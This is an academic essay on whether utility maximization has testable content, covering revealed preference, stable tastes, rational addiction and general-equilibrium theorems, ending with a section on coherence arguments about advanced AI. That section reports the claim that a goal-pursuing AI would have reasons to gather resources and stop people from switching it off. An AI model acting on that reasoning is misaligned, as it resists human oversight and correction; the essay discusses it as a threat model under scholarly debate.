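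Christopher Clarke, whose work Beck discusses, defends behaviourism by treating "preference" as a technical term. On his definition, "she prefers coffee to tea" means that she would choose coffee in certain circumstances where tea is available. Those circumstances can include her beliefs, so Romeo is no longer a counterexample. Guala thinks this defeats the purpose of behaviourism, because it reintroduces the psychology that behaviourists wanted to avoid.

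Beck uses an example of Guala's to show what else this account leaves out. Tony and Vince both refuse to contribute to a Christmas fair. Tony refuses because he thinks nobody else will contribute, and he regrets that the fair won't take place. Vince refuses because he hates Christmas fairs. Clarke can say that Tony would contribute if he expected others to, while Vince would not. But Tony's regret gives us a reason to expect this difference before we see either man change his behaviour, and Beck doubts that a behaviourist can explain why. A behaviourist could answer that people who express regret have often contributed when they expected others to. That would make the regret useful for prediction, but it wouldn't explain how Tony's regret is connected to his refusal.

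Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, argues that the circularity argument relies on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject in favour of a unificationist one. On unificationist accounts, a theory explains facts by deriving many of them from a few general patterns. One ranking that accounts for a hundred café orders would then explain them, even if it isn't their cause. But a summary can unify facts and still leave out what produced them, as when a formula might predict the tides without any reference to the moon.

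Beck also considers a suggestion, which he finds in Vredenburgh's paper and elsewhere, that preferences could be causes even if they are only choices. On this view, one choice causes another if changing the first would change the second. By the independence condition, a customer who prefers coffee to tea also prefers a coin toss for a coffee to a coin toss for a tea. If we change only her choice of drink, say by jogging her arm so that she picks up the tea, we have no reason to expect her to choose differently between the coin tosses. But if we change her taste for coffee, we should expect both choices to change. Beck concludes that the two choices have a common cause, and that it makes more sense to call that cause a preference than to call either choice one.

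### Is it true by definition?

Gul and Pesendorfer, and Clarke, treat "she chose what she preferred" as true by definition, and so does Thoma once the economist has described the options as the chooser sees them. They can accept this because it doesn't imply that anyone's choices fit a single ordering. Vredenburgh can add that the ordering explains the choices by unifying them, so the theory need not be empty even if preference is tied to each individual choice by definition.

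Guala's view adds the claim that something in the customer produces her choices. This claim could be false even if her choices fit a preference ordering perfectly, for example if a waiter brought her coffee whatever she asked for.

Mentalists don't answer the charge just by treating preference as a state of mind. As Beck observes, Hausman's account makes it almost true by definition that a person with correct beliefs chooses what she prefers, because the preference already includes everything she considers relevant. The explanation is more informative when we can learn what she prefers without relying on her choices. If the woman with the meeting tells us that she wants to stay calm and thinks coffee makes her nervous, we can predict that she will order tea even if we have never seen her order anything.

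## Does the content come from assuming stable and identical tastes?

If the woman orders coffee before her next important meeting, an economist can still say that she maximizes utility by adding that her tastes have changed. If he may assume that her tastes change daily, he can fit a separate utility function to each day's receipt, whatever she orders. Even the two café receipts that conflicted no longer do if she preferred tea on the first day and coffee on the second.

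If a customer's tastes can change from day to day, any series of orders fits utility maximization. The same is true if coffee on Tuesday counts as a different good from coffee on Wednesday. Likewise, if two customers with the same income buy different drinks at the same prices, the economist can say that their tastes differ. Bruce Caldwell was therefore right that a test on purchases over time tests stable tastes along with maximization. A critic who says that maximization borrows its content from other assumptions will add that most of the content comes from assuming stable tastes.

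### A rule against changing tastes

The Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed to forbid explaining behavior by differences in taste. Their paper takes its title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, from the saying that there is no arguing about tastes. The saying usually means that an argument ends once it comes down to a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker took it to mean that we don't argue about tastes for the same reason that we don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. On their view, an economist who sees two people behave differently must therefore keep looking for a difference in their prices or incomes.

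In "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum," Stigler and Becker didn't claim to have proved that tastes are stable and identical. They called it an assertion about the world, and said that economists should choose between this view and the view that tastes change and differ by seeing which gives more useful results. They objected to explanations based on changes in taste because these allow "endless degrees of freedom," whereas an explanation based on prices has to respect the law of demand. They also called their hypothesis trivial in one respect, since it only requires economists to apply standard economics as widely as possible.

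People with similar incomes who face the same shop prices still buy very different things, which is an obvious difficulty for the assumption of identical tastes. Stigler and Becker answered that the relevant prices differ from shop prices.

### How listening makes music cheaper

In the household production model, people use market goods, time and skills to produce what Stigler and Becker call commodities, such as health, prestige or the enjoyment of music, and they get utility only from these commodities. A household maximizes *U*(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₘ), where each *Z* is the amount of one commodity, and a production function gives the amount it can produce from its goods, time and skills. Nobody sells commodities, but each has a shadow price, which is the household's cost of producing one more unit.

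Their main example comes from Alfred Marshall, who had observed that the more good music a person hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explain the same behaviour with a taste that never changes:

1. A listener's utility depends on how much music appreciation she produces and on her other commodities.
2. She produces appreciation from listening time and musical skill, and an hour yields more appreciation if she has more skill.
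3. Her skill depends on her education and on how much music she has appreciated before.
4. Listening now therefore lowers the shadow price of appreciation later, and she responds to the lower price by consuming more of it.

Suppose a listener could earn $20 an hour, and an hour of music initially gives her one unit of appreciation. Each unit costs her $20 in forgone wages. After a year of concerts, an hour gives her two units, so a unit costs $10. If she used to consume 10 units a month and now consumes 30, her listening time has risen from 10 hours to 15. But if she now consumes only 15, it has fallen to 7.5 hours. The model therefore predicts that she will spend more time on music only if her demand for appreciation responds strongly enough to its price.

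Listening is also an investment, so the full shadow price is *w*/*MP* − *A*. Here *w* is the hourly wage, *MP* is the appreciation an extra hour yields, and *A* is the value of the listening time that today's appreciation will save her in future. *A* shrinks towards zero as she nears the end of her life, because she has fewer years left to use her skill. She therefore has a reason to spend time listening to music when she is young, even though she isn't yet good at it.

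Heroin works the other way round. The commodity is euphoria, and using heroin now reduces the user's ability to produce euphoria later. If a unit of euphoria takes one dose at first and two doses later, its price has doubled. A user who then cuts back from 10 units of euphoria to 8 will go from 10 doses to 16. He uses more heroin even though his tastes have not changed.

### Skill or taste?

Whether assuming stable tastes adds content depends on what limits the listener's skill. Suppose she gets θ units of enjoyment from an hour of music, and θ doubles over a year. One economist calls θ her taste for music and another calls it her skill. Both use the same formula and predict the same choices. If θ can take any value at any time, neither economist has ruled anything out.

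Tyler Cowen raised an objection of this kind to the fixed-taste theory in 1989. He argued that economists who can't observe a household's skills and shadow prices can adjust them as freely as they used to adjust its tastes. The theory also departs from ordinary usage. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, an essay that borrows Stigler and Becker's title, Callahan (2001) says that if he liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year, he would call that a change of taste.

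Stigler and Becker limit θ by making it depend on education and past listening. This gives their theory content, because it implies that a woman who has heard no music for a year shouldn't suddenly start going to concerts if her income, her education and ticket prices haven't changed. But an economist who calls θ a taste could also assume that it depends on past listening, and he would make the same prediction. The content comes from the rule about how θ changes, whether or not θ is called a taste.

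Stigler and Becker's treatment of advertising is looser. They assume that an advertisement makes the buyer believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that she gets more of some commodity from each unit of the product. If an advertisement persuades a café customer that a certain coffee makes her look sophisticated, her taste for sophistication hasn't changed, but the price of sophistication has fallen. They argue that this is more than a change of wording because it implies that firms have more reason to advertise when the market for the commodity is more competitive. But they admit in a footnote that this might not hold if firms in competitive markets find it harder to set their products apart. So the prediction also depends on an assumption about what advertising can do, which doesn't follow from fixed tastes.

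Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter had also pointed out in 1975 that a shadow price can separate circumstances from tastes only if it doesn't depend on tastes. It does if the household's unit costs change with the amount it produces, or if one activity produces two commodities at once, as when someone cooks dinner and enjoys the cooking. Similarly, a person who cares more about music will listen more, become more skilled and face a lower shadow price for music next year, so a difference in prices between two people may have begun as a difference in taste.

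Varian's proof about missing data is a problem here too, because we observe neither the price nor the quantity of music appreciation. But *Demand Analysis with Partially Observed Prices* (Crawford and Polisson, 2016) shows that a meaningful revealed preference test is still possible when a price is missing only because the household didn't buy the product, as is often the case in shopping surveys. A household production theory can also be tested if it connects its unobserved skills to observed data, such as past purchases.

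### The tax that hasn't happened yet

Addiction became the main test of the fixed-taste approach because the theory of addiction links current utility to past consumption. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) assume that a person's utility depends on her current consumption of the addictive good, her other consumption, and a stock *S* that summarizes her past consumption of the addictive good. The stock grows as she consumes and wears off at a constant rate. A forward-looking smoker counts the full price of a cigarette, which is its shop price plus the money value of the harm it will do her later.

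"A Theory of Rational Addiction" defines someone as potentially addicted if consuming more now would lead her to consume more later. Past smoking can make a cigarette more enjoyable without meeting this definition, because it can also make the harm from further smoking worse. In the paper's simplified model, the condition is (σ + 2δ)*u*꜀ₛ > −*u*ₛₛ. The term *u*꜀ₛ measures how much a larger stock of past consumption adds to the value of consuming now, and −*u*ₛₛ measures how quickly each addition to that stock becomes more damaging. σ is the rate at which she discounts the future, and δ is the rate at which the stock wears off. Someone who cares little about the future, or whose past smoking wears off quickly, meets the condition more easily.

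The model's distinctive prediction is that a smoker who expects cigarettes to become more expensive will smoke less today. To see why, suppose a woman smokes *a* packs a week this year and *b* packs a week next year. She will choose the amounts that satisfy

14 − *a* + *b*/2 − 9 = this year's price
14 − *b* + *a*/2 = next year's price

On the left of the first line, 14 − *a* is what her last weekly pack is worth to her this year. The *b*/2 is the extra enjoyment it will add to next year's smoking, and the 9 is the later damage to her health. If a pack costs $4 in both years, she smokes 8 packs a week this year and 14 next year. If the government instead announces that next year's price will be $7, she will smoke only 10 packs a week next year. That gives her less reason to build up the habit, so she cuts down to 6 this year, before the price changes.

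A myopic smoker, who ignores the future, sets 14 − *a* equal to $4 and smokes 10 packs a week this year whatever the government announces. Both women have fixed tastes and maximize something, but we could tell them apart by how they respond to an announced tax.

Becker and Murphy considered the objection that their theory differs from theories of changing tastes only in language. They replied that many of those theories describe two personalities fighting for control of a person, one of whom might join Alcoholics Anonymous to restrain the other, whereas in their own theory present and future behaviour belong to one consistent plan. This is a good reply, because the plan implies something about how people respond to future prices. But the reply defends foresight and consistency more than the ban on appealing to tastes.

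They also loosened the theory by letting events other than past smoking, such as a divorce or a war, add directly to the stock. Otherwise, all teenagers who had never smoked would have the same stock, an implication they found unattractive. An economist can check whether someone has divorced or gone to war, but an economist who is free to add any "experience" can explain any teenager's behavior.

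They also suggested that educated people smoke less partly because they care more about the future, which is a difference in taste. Eleven years earlier, Stigler and Becker had claimed that assuming differences in taste had never illuminated any significant behaviour, and that stable preferences, consistently applied, rule out any discounting of the future.

### Cigarettes and milk

Becker and Murphy had some evidence that smokers look ahead. In the eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964, cigarette consumption per person was reduced by an estimated 34 per cent. They thought this "blatantly contradicts" the view that most smokers are myopic. It suggests that people respond to news about harm that is decades away. But smoking may also have become less fashionable in those years, so the decline doesn't show that tastes stayed the same.

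Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy published a more direct test in 1994, using cigarette sales per person in American states from 1955 to 1985. They estimated how sales in one year depended on sales in the year before and the year after, using prices and taxes to separate the effect of the habit from other influences. Higher past and future prices were both associated with less smoking in the present, as the theory predicts. Smoking also responded almost twice as strongly to a price change in the long run as in the short run. The effect of the next year's sales relative to the previous year's should show how much smokers discount the future, but the estimates implied implausibly heavy discounting.

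Auld and Grootendorst's *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (2004) applied the same method to goods that nobody considers addictive. Milk, eggs and oranges all came out as rationally addictive. Using simulated data, they found that the method tends to indicate addiction for any good whose consumption changes slowly from year to year. This year's milk sales resemble next year's because families don't change their habits much, but the method treats the resemblance as evidence of planning. It can also give false results if even a small part of the variation in prices is a response to demand. They concluded that yearly totals often can't be used to distinguish rational addiction from simple persistence.

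This is a failure of power like the one in Varian's test on postwar consumption. Dragone and Raggi trace the problem to the equation that Becker and his colleagues estimated, in which consumption depends on both the previous and the following year. Using a different equation derived from the same theory, they find that milk drinkers have habits but don't look ahead, while cigarette consumption still fits rational addiction. If that result holds up, it is much better evidence for the theory than the 1994 study could give, because the new test can distinguish cigarettes from milk.

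### Which assumption does the predicting?

In 1986 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Herbert Simon both argued that maximization contributes little to economists' predictions. Simon thought economists' conclusions depend heavily on auxiliary assumptions about what people want and believe, and very little on whether people maximize. Arrow called the hypothesis of rationality weak by itself, and thought the most dangerous assumption economists add to it is that everyone is alike. In his view, this assumption denies the differences that give people a reason to trade. Economists are tempted to make it because rational people with different tastes can produce almost any pattern of total demand.

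Simon's claim fits a tobacco tax well. Suppose a shopper has $60 a week and picks a point on her budget line at random. At $4 a pack she buys from 0 to 15 packs, or 7.5 on average. At $5 she buys from 0 to 12, or 6 on average. Becker pointed out in 1962 that budgets alone produce this drop, so an economist can predict that a tax will reduce average smoking without assuming that anyone maximizes.

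The announced tax is different. We can take the example of the smoker and change one assumption at a time:

| Change to the example | Packs a week this year, before and after the announcement |
|---|---|
| None | 8, then 6 |
| She ignores the future | 10, then 10 |
| Smoking now doesn't affect her enjoyment next year | 1, then 1 |
| She picks at random from this year's budget | 7.5 on average, both times |
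| Her tastes may change when she hears the announcement | any numbers |

The prediction doesn't follow from any single row. It requires both that she maximize over both years and that we keep the assumption about habits. That assumption also determines the prediction's direction. If smoking now made later cigarettes *less* enjoyable, an announced tax could be a reason to smoke more this year. Simon is therefore right that maximization alone doesn't determine whether she will smoke more or less, but wrong if he means that we could do without it here.

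Becker's own work supports Simon's side better than this example does. Stigler and Becker argued that imprisoning heroin dealers would have a relatively small effect on addicts' use, because demand for harmfully addictive goods doesn't respond much to price. Becker and Murphy argued that severe punishments that make heroin much more expensive would greatly reduce demand for it in the long run. The difference is partly because the later paper covers a longer period and includes people who never start. Even so, a government would get nearly opposite advice from two theories that both assume fixed tastes and maximization. They differ in their assumptions about how past use affects present use.

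### Counting tastes

Economists can also test directly whether tastes are stable or shared. They can apply GARP to one person's purchases over time to test whether that person's tastes are stable, or to the purchases of many people, each observed once, to test whether they could all have the same utility function. Crawford and De Rock describe a 1995 study by John Gross that ran the second test on 1976 data from American households and found that the households did not share a utility function.

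That result is less damning than it sounds, because a single household with unusual tastes can cause the failure. Mark Dean and Daniel Martin therefore looked for the largest group of people whose purchases fit a single utility function. Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, looked instead for the smallest number of utility functions that would account for everyone's purchases. *N* households form 2ᴺ possible groups, which is too many to check, so they designed a procedure that finds an upper and a lower limit on the number of utility functions needed.

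In a study of the milk purchases of 500 Danish households, no single utility function could explain more than about two-thirds of the households, but four or five were enough for all 500. Identical tastes therefore look false for milk, but the data can be explained without giving each household its own utility function. As with a pass rate, how impressive this result is depends on how many utility functions would be needed to explain shoppers who chose at random at the same prices.

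Cosaert (2019), in *What Types are There?*, made the counting easier by turning it into a colouring puzzle. We draw a dot for each person and join two dots if those people's purchases would violate WARP together. The number of types is the smallest number of colours we need to give joined dots different colours. This method can miss conflicts that involve more than two people. If the three receipts for coffee, tea and juice that formed a circle had come from three customers, no two dots would be joined and we would count one type, but we would count two using GARP.

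Counting types also doesn't tell us how different they are, as *A Non-Parametric Approach to Heterogeneity Analysis* (2025) points out. Surana (2025), in *How different are we?*, measures the distance between two people's preferences as the share of pairs they rank in opposite ways. If one person ranks coffee over tea over juice and another ranks tea over coffee over juice, they disagree about one of the three pairs, so their distance is 1/3. Since purchases don't reveal a complete ranking, she calculates the smallest and largest distances consistent with what each person bought. She then uses these to group American households with similar preferences. These groups predicted new purchases much more accurately than groups based on observed characteristics.

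These results count against the claim that differences in taste have never illuminated anything. Stigler and Becker can reply that they claimed people have the same tastes for commodities such as health and pleasure, while all of these tests examine tastes for goods bought in shops. Two Danish households might want health and pleasure equally and differ only in their skill at getting them from skimmed milk. For skill to be more than a new name for taste, an economist would have to measure it separately, for example by finding out what each household grew up drinking, and show that it predicts which milk they buy.

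## Does individual maximization restrict what markets do?

Revealed preference tests need a record of what each person bought, but economists often see only prices and market totals. GARP restricts one customer's receipts, but that restriction may not survive when we add up the purchases of a thousand customers. *Testable implications of general equilibrium theory* (Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues, 2002) quotes Arrow's statement, from a survey, that "in the aggregate, the hypothesis of rational behavior has in general no implications". Arrow was referring to a theorem from the 1970s about total demand.

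### Excess demand

The theorem is about an exchange economy, where people arrive with goods, called their endowments, and trade them at market prices. A person's income is the value of her endowment. The market's excess demand for coffee is the amount people want to consume minus the amount they brought. A Walrasian equilibrium, named after Léon Walras, is a set of prices at which excess demand is zero for every good.

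Let *z*(*p*) be the list of excess demands at prices *p*. If everyone maximizes a well-behaved utility function, *z* is continuous, so small price changes never make it jump. It is also homogeneous of degree zero, so doubling all prices leaves excess demands unchanged, because everyone's income doubles too. Finally, it satisfies Walras's law, *p*·*z*(*p*) = 0, because everyone spends exactly her income, so the goods people want to buy are worth as much as the goods they want to sell.

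None of these properties requires maximization. Customers who set their spending on each drink by an arbitrary formula would produce all three, as long as the formula had no jumps, used up their incomes and depended only on relative prices.

The American economist Hugo Sonnenschein asked whether maximization implies anything more. In *Market Excess Demand Functions* (1972), he showed that the excess demand for one good can follow any polynomial over some range of prices. In 1974 Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu settled the question for all goods at once. By the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, if we take any function with the three properties and keep every relative price above some positive minimum, there is an exchange economy of utility maximizers with exactly that excess demand. The economy needs only as many consumers as there are goods.

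### Consumers made to order

To produce a given function *f*, the proof gives each good its own consumer. Since only relative prices matter, we can scale them so that their squares add up to 1. The coffee consumer buys coffee and pays for it by selling a little of every good, in amounts proportional to their prices. For each unit she buys, she sells *p*꜀*p*ⱼ units of each good *j*, where *p*꜀ is the price of coffee. (The goods she sells include some coffee, which reduces her net purchase.) Her sales bring in *p*꜀ times the sum of the squared prices. Since that sum is 1, she earns *p*꜀, which is the price of the unit she bought.

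This consumer's trades satisfy SARP, so some preference ordering rationalizes them. If she could have afforded, at prices *p*, the trade she makes at prices *q*, then *p*꜀ ≤ *q*꜀(*p*·*q*). Two different price lists scaled in this way have *p*·*q* < 1, so coffee must be cheaper at *p*. Every step in a chain of revealed preferences therefore leads to a higher price of coffee, and the chain can't return to its start.

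The calculation doesn't depend on how many units she buys, as long as the number is positive. *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* (2025) proves more generally that multiplying a maximizer's excess demand by any suitable positive function gives the excess demand of another maximizer. We can therefore choose the quantities freely. Let the consumer for each good *i* buy *f*ᵢ(*p*) + *kp*ᵢ units of it, where *k* is large enough to make all these quantities positive. Together the consumers buy *f*(*p*) + *kp*. By Walras's law, their sales add up to *kp*, so their total excess demand is *f*(*p*).

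The minimum price is necessary because no *k* would be large enough if *p*ᵢ could approach zero while *f*ᵢ stayed negative. The consumers also need endowments large enough to cover their sales. Debreu's full proof takes more work because it makes the preferences continuous and ensures that more is always better.

Economists still use the theorem as a tool. *Monodromy of Walrasian Equilibrium Prices* (2026) builds a three-good economy with an unwanted term in its excess demand, then uses Debreu's theorem to add three consumers who cancel that term.

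### Three prices for a coffee

Suppose tea costs $1 and the excess demand for coffee at price *p* is −(*p* − ½)(*p* − 1)(*p* − 2), for prices between 25 cents and $4. By the theorem, two utility maximizers could produce this excess demand. The market has equilibria at coffee prices of 50 cents, $1 and $2, and maximization doesn't determine which one we will see.

Economists have usually modelled the path to equilibrium as *tâtonnement*, a process in which each good's price rises while excess demand for the good is positive and falls while excess demand is negative. If coffee costs slightly more than $1 in this market, excess demand is positive, so the price climbs to $2. If it costs slightly less than $1, the price falls to 50 cents. The equilibrium at $1 is therefore unstable.

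Excess demand for a good can rise with its price because people's incomes come from what they own. When coffee becomes more expensive, the people who own coffee become richer, and they may keep more of it for themselves.

With three or more goods, prices may never settle. In 1960, Herbert Scarf constructed an example with three people, three goods and a single equilibrium that prices don't approach. Brown (1997), in *Three Lectures on the Walrasian Hypotheses for Exchange Economies*, thinks one of the theorem's most important effects was to end the search for reasonable conditions under which *tâtonnement* always reaches equilibrium, though he adds that some economists kept looking.

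### Why identical tastes are not enough

Stigler and Becker's assumption that everyone has the same tastes is not enough by itself to restrict excess demand beyond the three properties. In 1986 Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved that any function with those properties can still be the excess demand of people who have identical preferences and fixed shares of total income, provided that the shares differ from person to person. A rich customer and a poor one with the same preferences can respond quite differently to a price change because they are choosing from different parts of the same ranking.

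If people have identical *homothetic* preferences, the market does behave like one large consumer who owns everything. People with such preferences buy drinks in the same proportions whatever their income, so an extra $10 buys the same drinks whoever receives it. Total demand then depends on total income and not on who has it.

That consumer obeys WARP, which is enough to rule out the market with three coffee prices. Suppose *p*\* is an equilibrium, so that at these prices she chooses the total endowment ω. At any other prices *p* she can still afford ω, because she owns it. If she chooses something else, *x*, then *x* is revealed preferred to ω, and WARP says that *x* must have cost more than ω at *p*\*. Since *z*(*p*) = *x* − ω, this means that *p*\*·*z*(*p*) > 0. Excess demand at *p* is therefore not zero, and *p* is not an equilibrium. (She might choose ω at both sets of prices if her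 indifference curve has a kink there.)

The same inequality implies that the equilibrium is stable. If each price changes at a rate equal to its excess demand, the squared distance between *p* and *p*\* changes at the rate 2(*p* − *p*\*)·*z*(*p*). By Walras's law this equals −2*p*\*·*z*(*p*), which is negative by the inequality, so prices keep getting closer to equilibrium.

People's tastes can also differ, as long as they are all homothetic and each person's share of total income is fixed. Brown credits this result to Eisenberg. But if income shares can change with prices, homothetic preferences can again produce any excess demand function. A higher coffee price shifts income towards coffee owners, and when tastes differ, total demand depends on who has the income.

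The borrowed-content charge is largely right about unique and stable equilibria. Economists prove uniqueness and stability using assumptions about tastes and incomes that don't follow from utility theory, although the proof also needs WARP. Werner Hildenbrand looked for a weaker assumption and showed that if people's characteristics are spread out in certain ways, market demand falls as prices rise even when some individuals' demand doesn't.

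### An impossible weekend

However, nobody can observe an excess demand function. Chiappori and colleagues point out that if markets are in equilibrium, we see excess demand only when it is zero. But we can see how prices change when people's endowments change. Brown and Matzkin (1996), in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold*, found that maximization restricts data of that kind.

They proved it with an example that has two people and two goods. Here is a version with numbers, in which Nina and Omar trade coffee and tea:

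| Day | Coffee | Tea | Nina brings | Omar brings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 4 teas | 1 coffee, 4 teas | 3 coffees, 8 teas |
| Sunday | $2 | $1 | 4 coffees, 2 teas | 4 coffees, 1 tea | 8 coffees, 3 teas |

Nina's endowment is worth $10 each day. We don't see what she ends up with, but on Saturday it can't include more than 3 coffees, because there are only 3. She therefore spends at least $7 on tea, which buys at least 3.5 teas. If she has *c* coffees on Saturday, the same basket would cost 5 + 1.5*c* dollars on Sunday, which is at most $9.50, so she could have afforded it on Sunday with at least $0.50 left over.

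The same reasoning, with the drinks swapped, shows that her Sunday basket would have cost at most $9.50 on Saturday. Each basket is strictly revealed preferred to the other, so Nina violates GARP however she and Omar divide the drinks. If both maximize non-satiated utility and neither's tastes change between the two days, these can't be equilibrium prices.

Carvajal (2002), in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold under Random Preferences*, explains the argument with Edgeworth boxes. Saturday's box is 3 coffees wide and 8 teas tall, and Sunday's is 8 wide and 3 tall. We measure Nina's basket from the bottom left corner and Omar's from the top right, so every point in a box is a way of dividing all that day's drinks between them. If we overlay the boxes with Nina's corners together, her two budget lines cross where she has 3⅓ of each drink, just outside both boxes. Inside its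 own day's box, each line lies entirely below the other day's line. So whichever point she chooses on each line within that day's box, she could have afforded each day's basket on the other day.

The contradiction requires both maximization and market clearing. If Nina could buy from outside, she could have had 6 coffees and 2 teas on Saturday, which would have cost $14 on Sunday. She could also have had that bundle if Omar had brought 6 coffees on Saturday instead of 1, and Omar would have had 2 coffees and 6 teas left. On Sunday each could have kept what they brought, and neither would have violated GARP.

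Brown and Matzkin's result doesn't contradict the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, which holds endowments fixed and lets prices vary. Brown and Matzkin let both vary, and their data include what each person owned.

### From one example to a general test

Brown and Matzkin also described how to test larger data sets. They combined the Afriat inequalities for each person with equations requiring everyone to spend exactly her income and the baskets to add up to the total endowment. The data are consistent with the model if this system has a solution. The unknowns are each person's basket, her utility levels and the value to her of an extra dollar. The value of an extra dollar multiplies the unknown basket, so these inequalities, unlike Afriat's, are not linear.

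Tarski and Seidenberg proved that we can always remove the unknowns from such a system and leave conditions on the data alone. For example, when *a* isn't zero, *ax*² + *bx* + *c* = 0 has a real solution exactly when *b*² − 4*ac* is not negative, so we can check whether a solution exists without finding *x*. Removing the unknowns could show that no data fit the theory, that all data fit it, or that some do and some don't. The existence of economies with equilibria rules out the first possibility, and an example like Nina's rules out the second.

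The calculation is very slow for large data sets. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2009), in *Testable implications of general equilibrium models*, proved that the problem is NP-complete. Unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false, this means no method can solve every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the size of the data. They proposed using integer programming, which handles many cases reasonably well in practice. They also suggested applying the theory to small groups such as households and villages, where an economist is more likely to know individual incomes.

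### What the economist has to see

If we know the prices and the totals for Saturday and Sunday, but not who brought what, the data are consistent with Nina and Omar both maximizing utility. Nina might have owned nearly everything on Saturday and Omar nearly everything on Sunday. Nina then couldn't have afforded her Saturday basket on Sunday, and Omar couldn't have afforded his Sunday basket on Saturday, so neither made inconsistent choices.

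Chiappori and colleagues proved that if we observe only prices and total endowments, and there are at least as many people as goods, then any sufficiently smooth relationship between the two can arise locally from utility maximizers, given a suitable way of dividing up the totals. If we observe individual endowments, utility maximization imposes strong restrictions. In most cases we could work out each person's preferences from how equilibrium prices respond to those endowments, without seeing anyone's purchases.

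An extra assumption can replace the missing data. If Nina and Omar have identical homothetic preferences, the market acts as one consumer, who took 3 coffees and 8 teas on Saturday and 8 coffees and 3 teas on Sunday. On each day the chosen basket cost $19 and the other would have cost $14, which violates GARP. The totals alone then refute the theory. So whether maximization has content in a market depends on both what the economist can observe and what he assumes.

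The restrictions can also disappear again if consumers may have paid different prices and the economist knows only the averages. *Price Heterogeneity as a Source of Heterogeneous Demand* (2022) studies this case. Differences in price can explain away violations that differences in taste can't, and the paper recovers Brown and Matzkin's result only by limiting how much prices may vary between people.

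Nina's tastes might also have changed overnight. Carvajal takes this objection seriously because psychologists have long treated choice as partly random. He supposes that we see a distribution of prices for each set of endowments, and asks whether one unchanging distribution of preferences could explain them all. There are still some data that no such distribution of preferences could explain.

Even good individual data can't test every claim economists make about equilibrium. Brown reports a result he proved with Chris Shannon about economies where each person's share of income is fixed. If any well-behaved utility functions fit a finite set of prices, incomes and total demands, then some also fit that make every observed equilibrium locally stable, with no other equilibrium very close to it. Data of this kind therefore can't refute local stability, even though utility maximization doesn't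 imply it. Afriat's theorem gives a similar result about concavity for a single shopper.

More recent papers study which outcomes can be ruled out in other settings. *Empirical Welfare Economics* (2021) gives a condition for whether proposed prices could be an equilibrium in a market, given people's endowments and existing revealed preference data on them. *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (2025) considers markets where people swap houses. If we know only who ended up where, we can explain any outcome by supposing that everyone got their favourite house. Economists therefore sort people into types and assume that everyone of the same type has the same preferences. Suppose two people of one type start with identical houses, and one ends up with a house that both consider better. The other could have taken her place in the swap without making the others in it worse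 off, so the outcome can't be stable in the strict sense.

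## Do coherence theorems constrain what an AI system will do?

Economists apply the maximization hypothesis to people and markets they can observe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic, applied a version of it to systems that nobody had built yet. The AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes Yudkowsky's summary in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The argument has three steps:

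1. An agent that violates the axioms of expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would never leave it worse off and would sometimes leave it better off.
2. If people can easily work out that a strategy is dominated, a sufficiently capable system can work it out too, and will stop following it.
3. People therefore won't be able to predict any violation of the axioms in such a system, and should expect it to look like a maximizer of expected utility.

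People call this a coherence argument, and call an agent coherent if it satisfies the axioms. Many readers added a fourth step, that a maximizer pursues goals. This step makes the argument alarming, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.

### Two ways to lose money

The axioms are usually von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions on preferences between lotteries: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

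A money pump is a series of trades, each of which an agent wants to make, that together leave it worse off. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. It is back where it started with $150 less, and if its preferences haven't changed, it will set off again. No utility function fits circular preferences like these.

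A trader can also exploit a violation of independence. An agent with the preferences that Tversky discussed prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Suppose it holds a ticket that pays $3,000 if it rains tomorrow, and the chance of rain is 25 per cent. For one cent, a trader offers to swap this ticket for one that gives an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 if it rains. The agent accepts, because the new ticket gives a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 overall. If it rains, the agent pays another cent to swap its 80 per cent chance for a certain $3,000. It ends up with what its first ticket would have paid, minus two cents if it rains and one cent if it doesn't. An agent that looked ahead might refuse the first swap, so this pump works only on agents that consider each trade separately.

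### A robot that only twitches

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the third step implies nothing about behaviour, because any behaviour maximizes some expected utility. A policy is a rule for what a system does after every possible history of actions and observations. For any policy, we can define a utility function *U*(*h*, *a*) that equals 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The policy gets 1 at every step, so Shah concluded that no other policy could do better.

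A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out that rewarding each step that follows a policy doesn't always make the policy optimal. Suppose a robot's policy is to twitch at every step, and it earns 1 for each twitch and 0 for keeping still. Its motor burns out after three steps, but will last for ten if the robot keeps still at the first. Twitching throughout earns 3, while keeping still once and then twitching earns 0 + 9 = 9, so the robot earns more by departing from its policy. The reward has to depend on the whole history. If a complete history has a utility of 1 when the robot always followed its policy and 0 when it ever deviated, twitching throughout earns 1 and keeping still once earns 0. Shah agreed, and explained that he had been imagining a system that never stops running.

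This is a stronger version of the fitting charge than the one that relies on a constant utility function. Shah's function ranks what the robot does strictly above everything else it could have done, so we can't exclude it by restricting ties.

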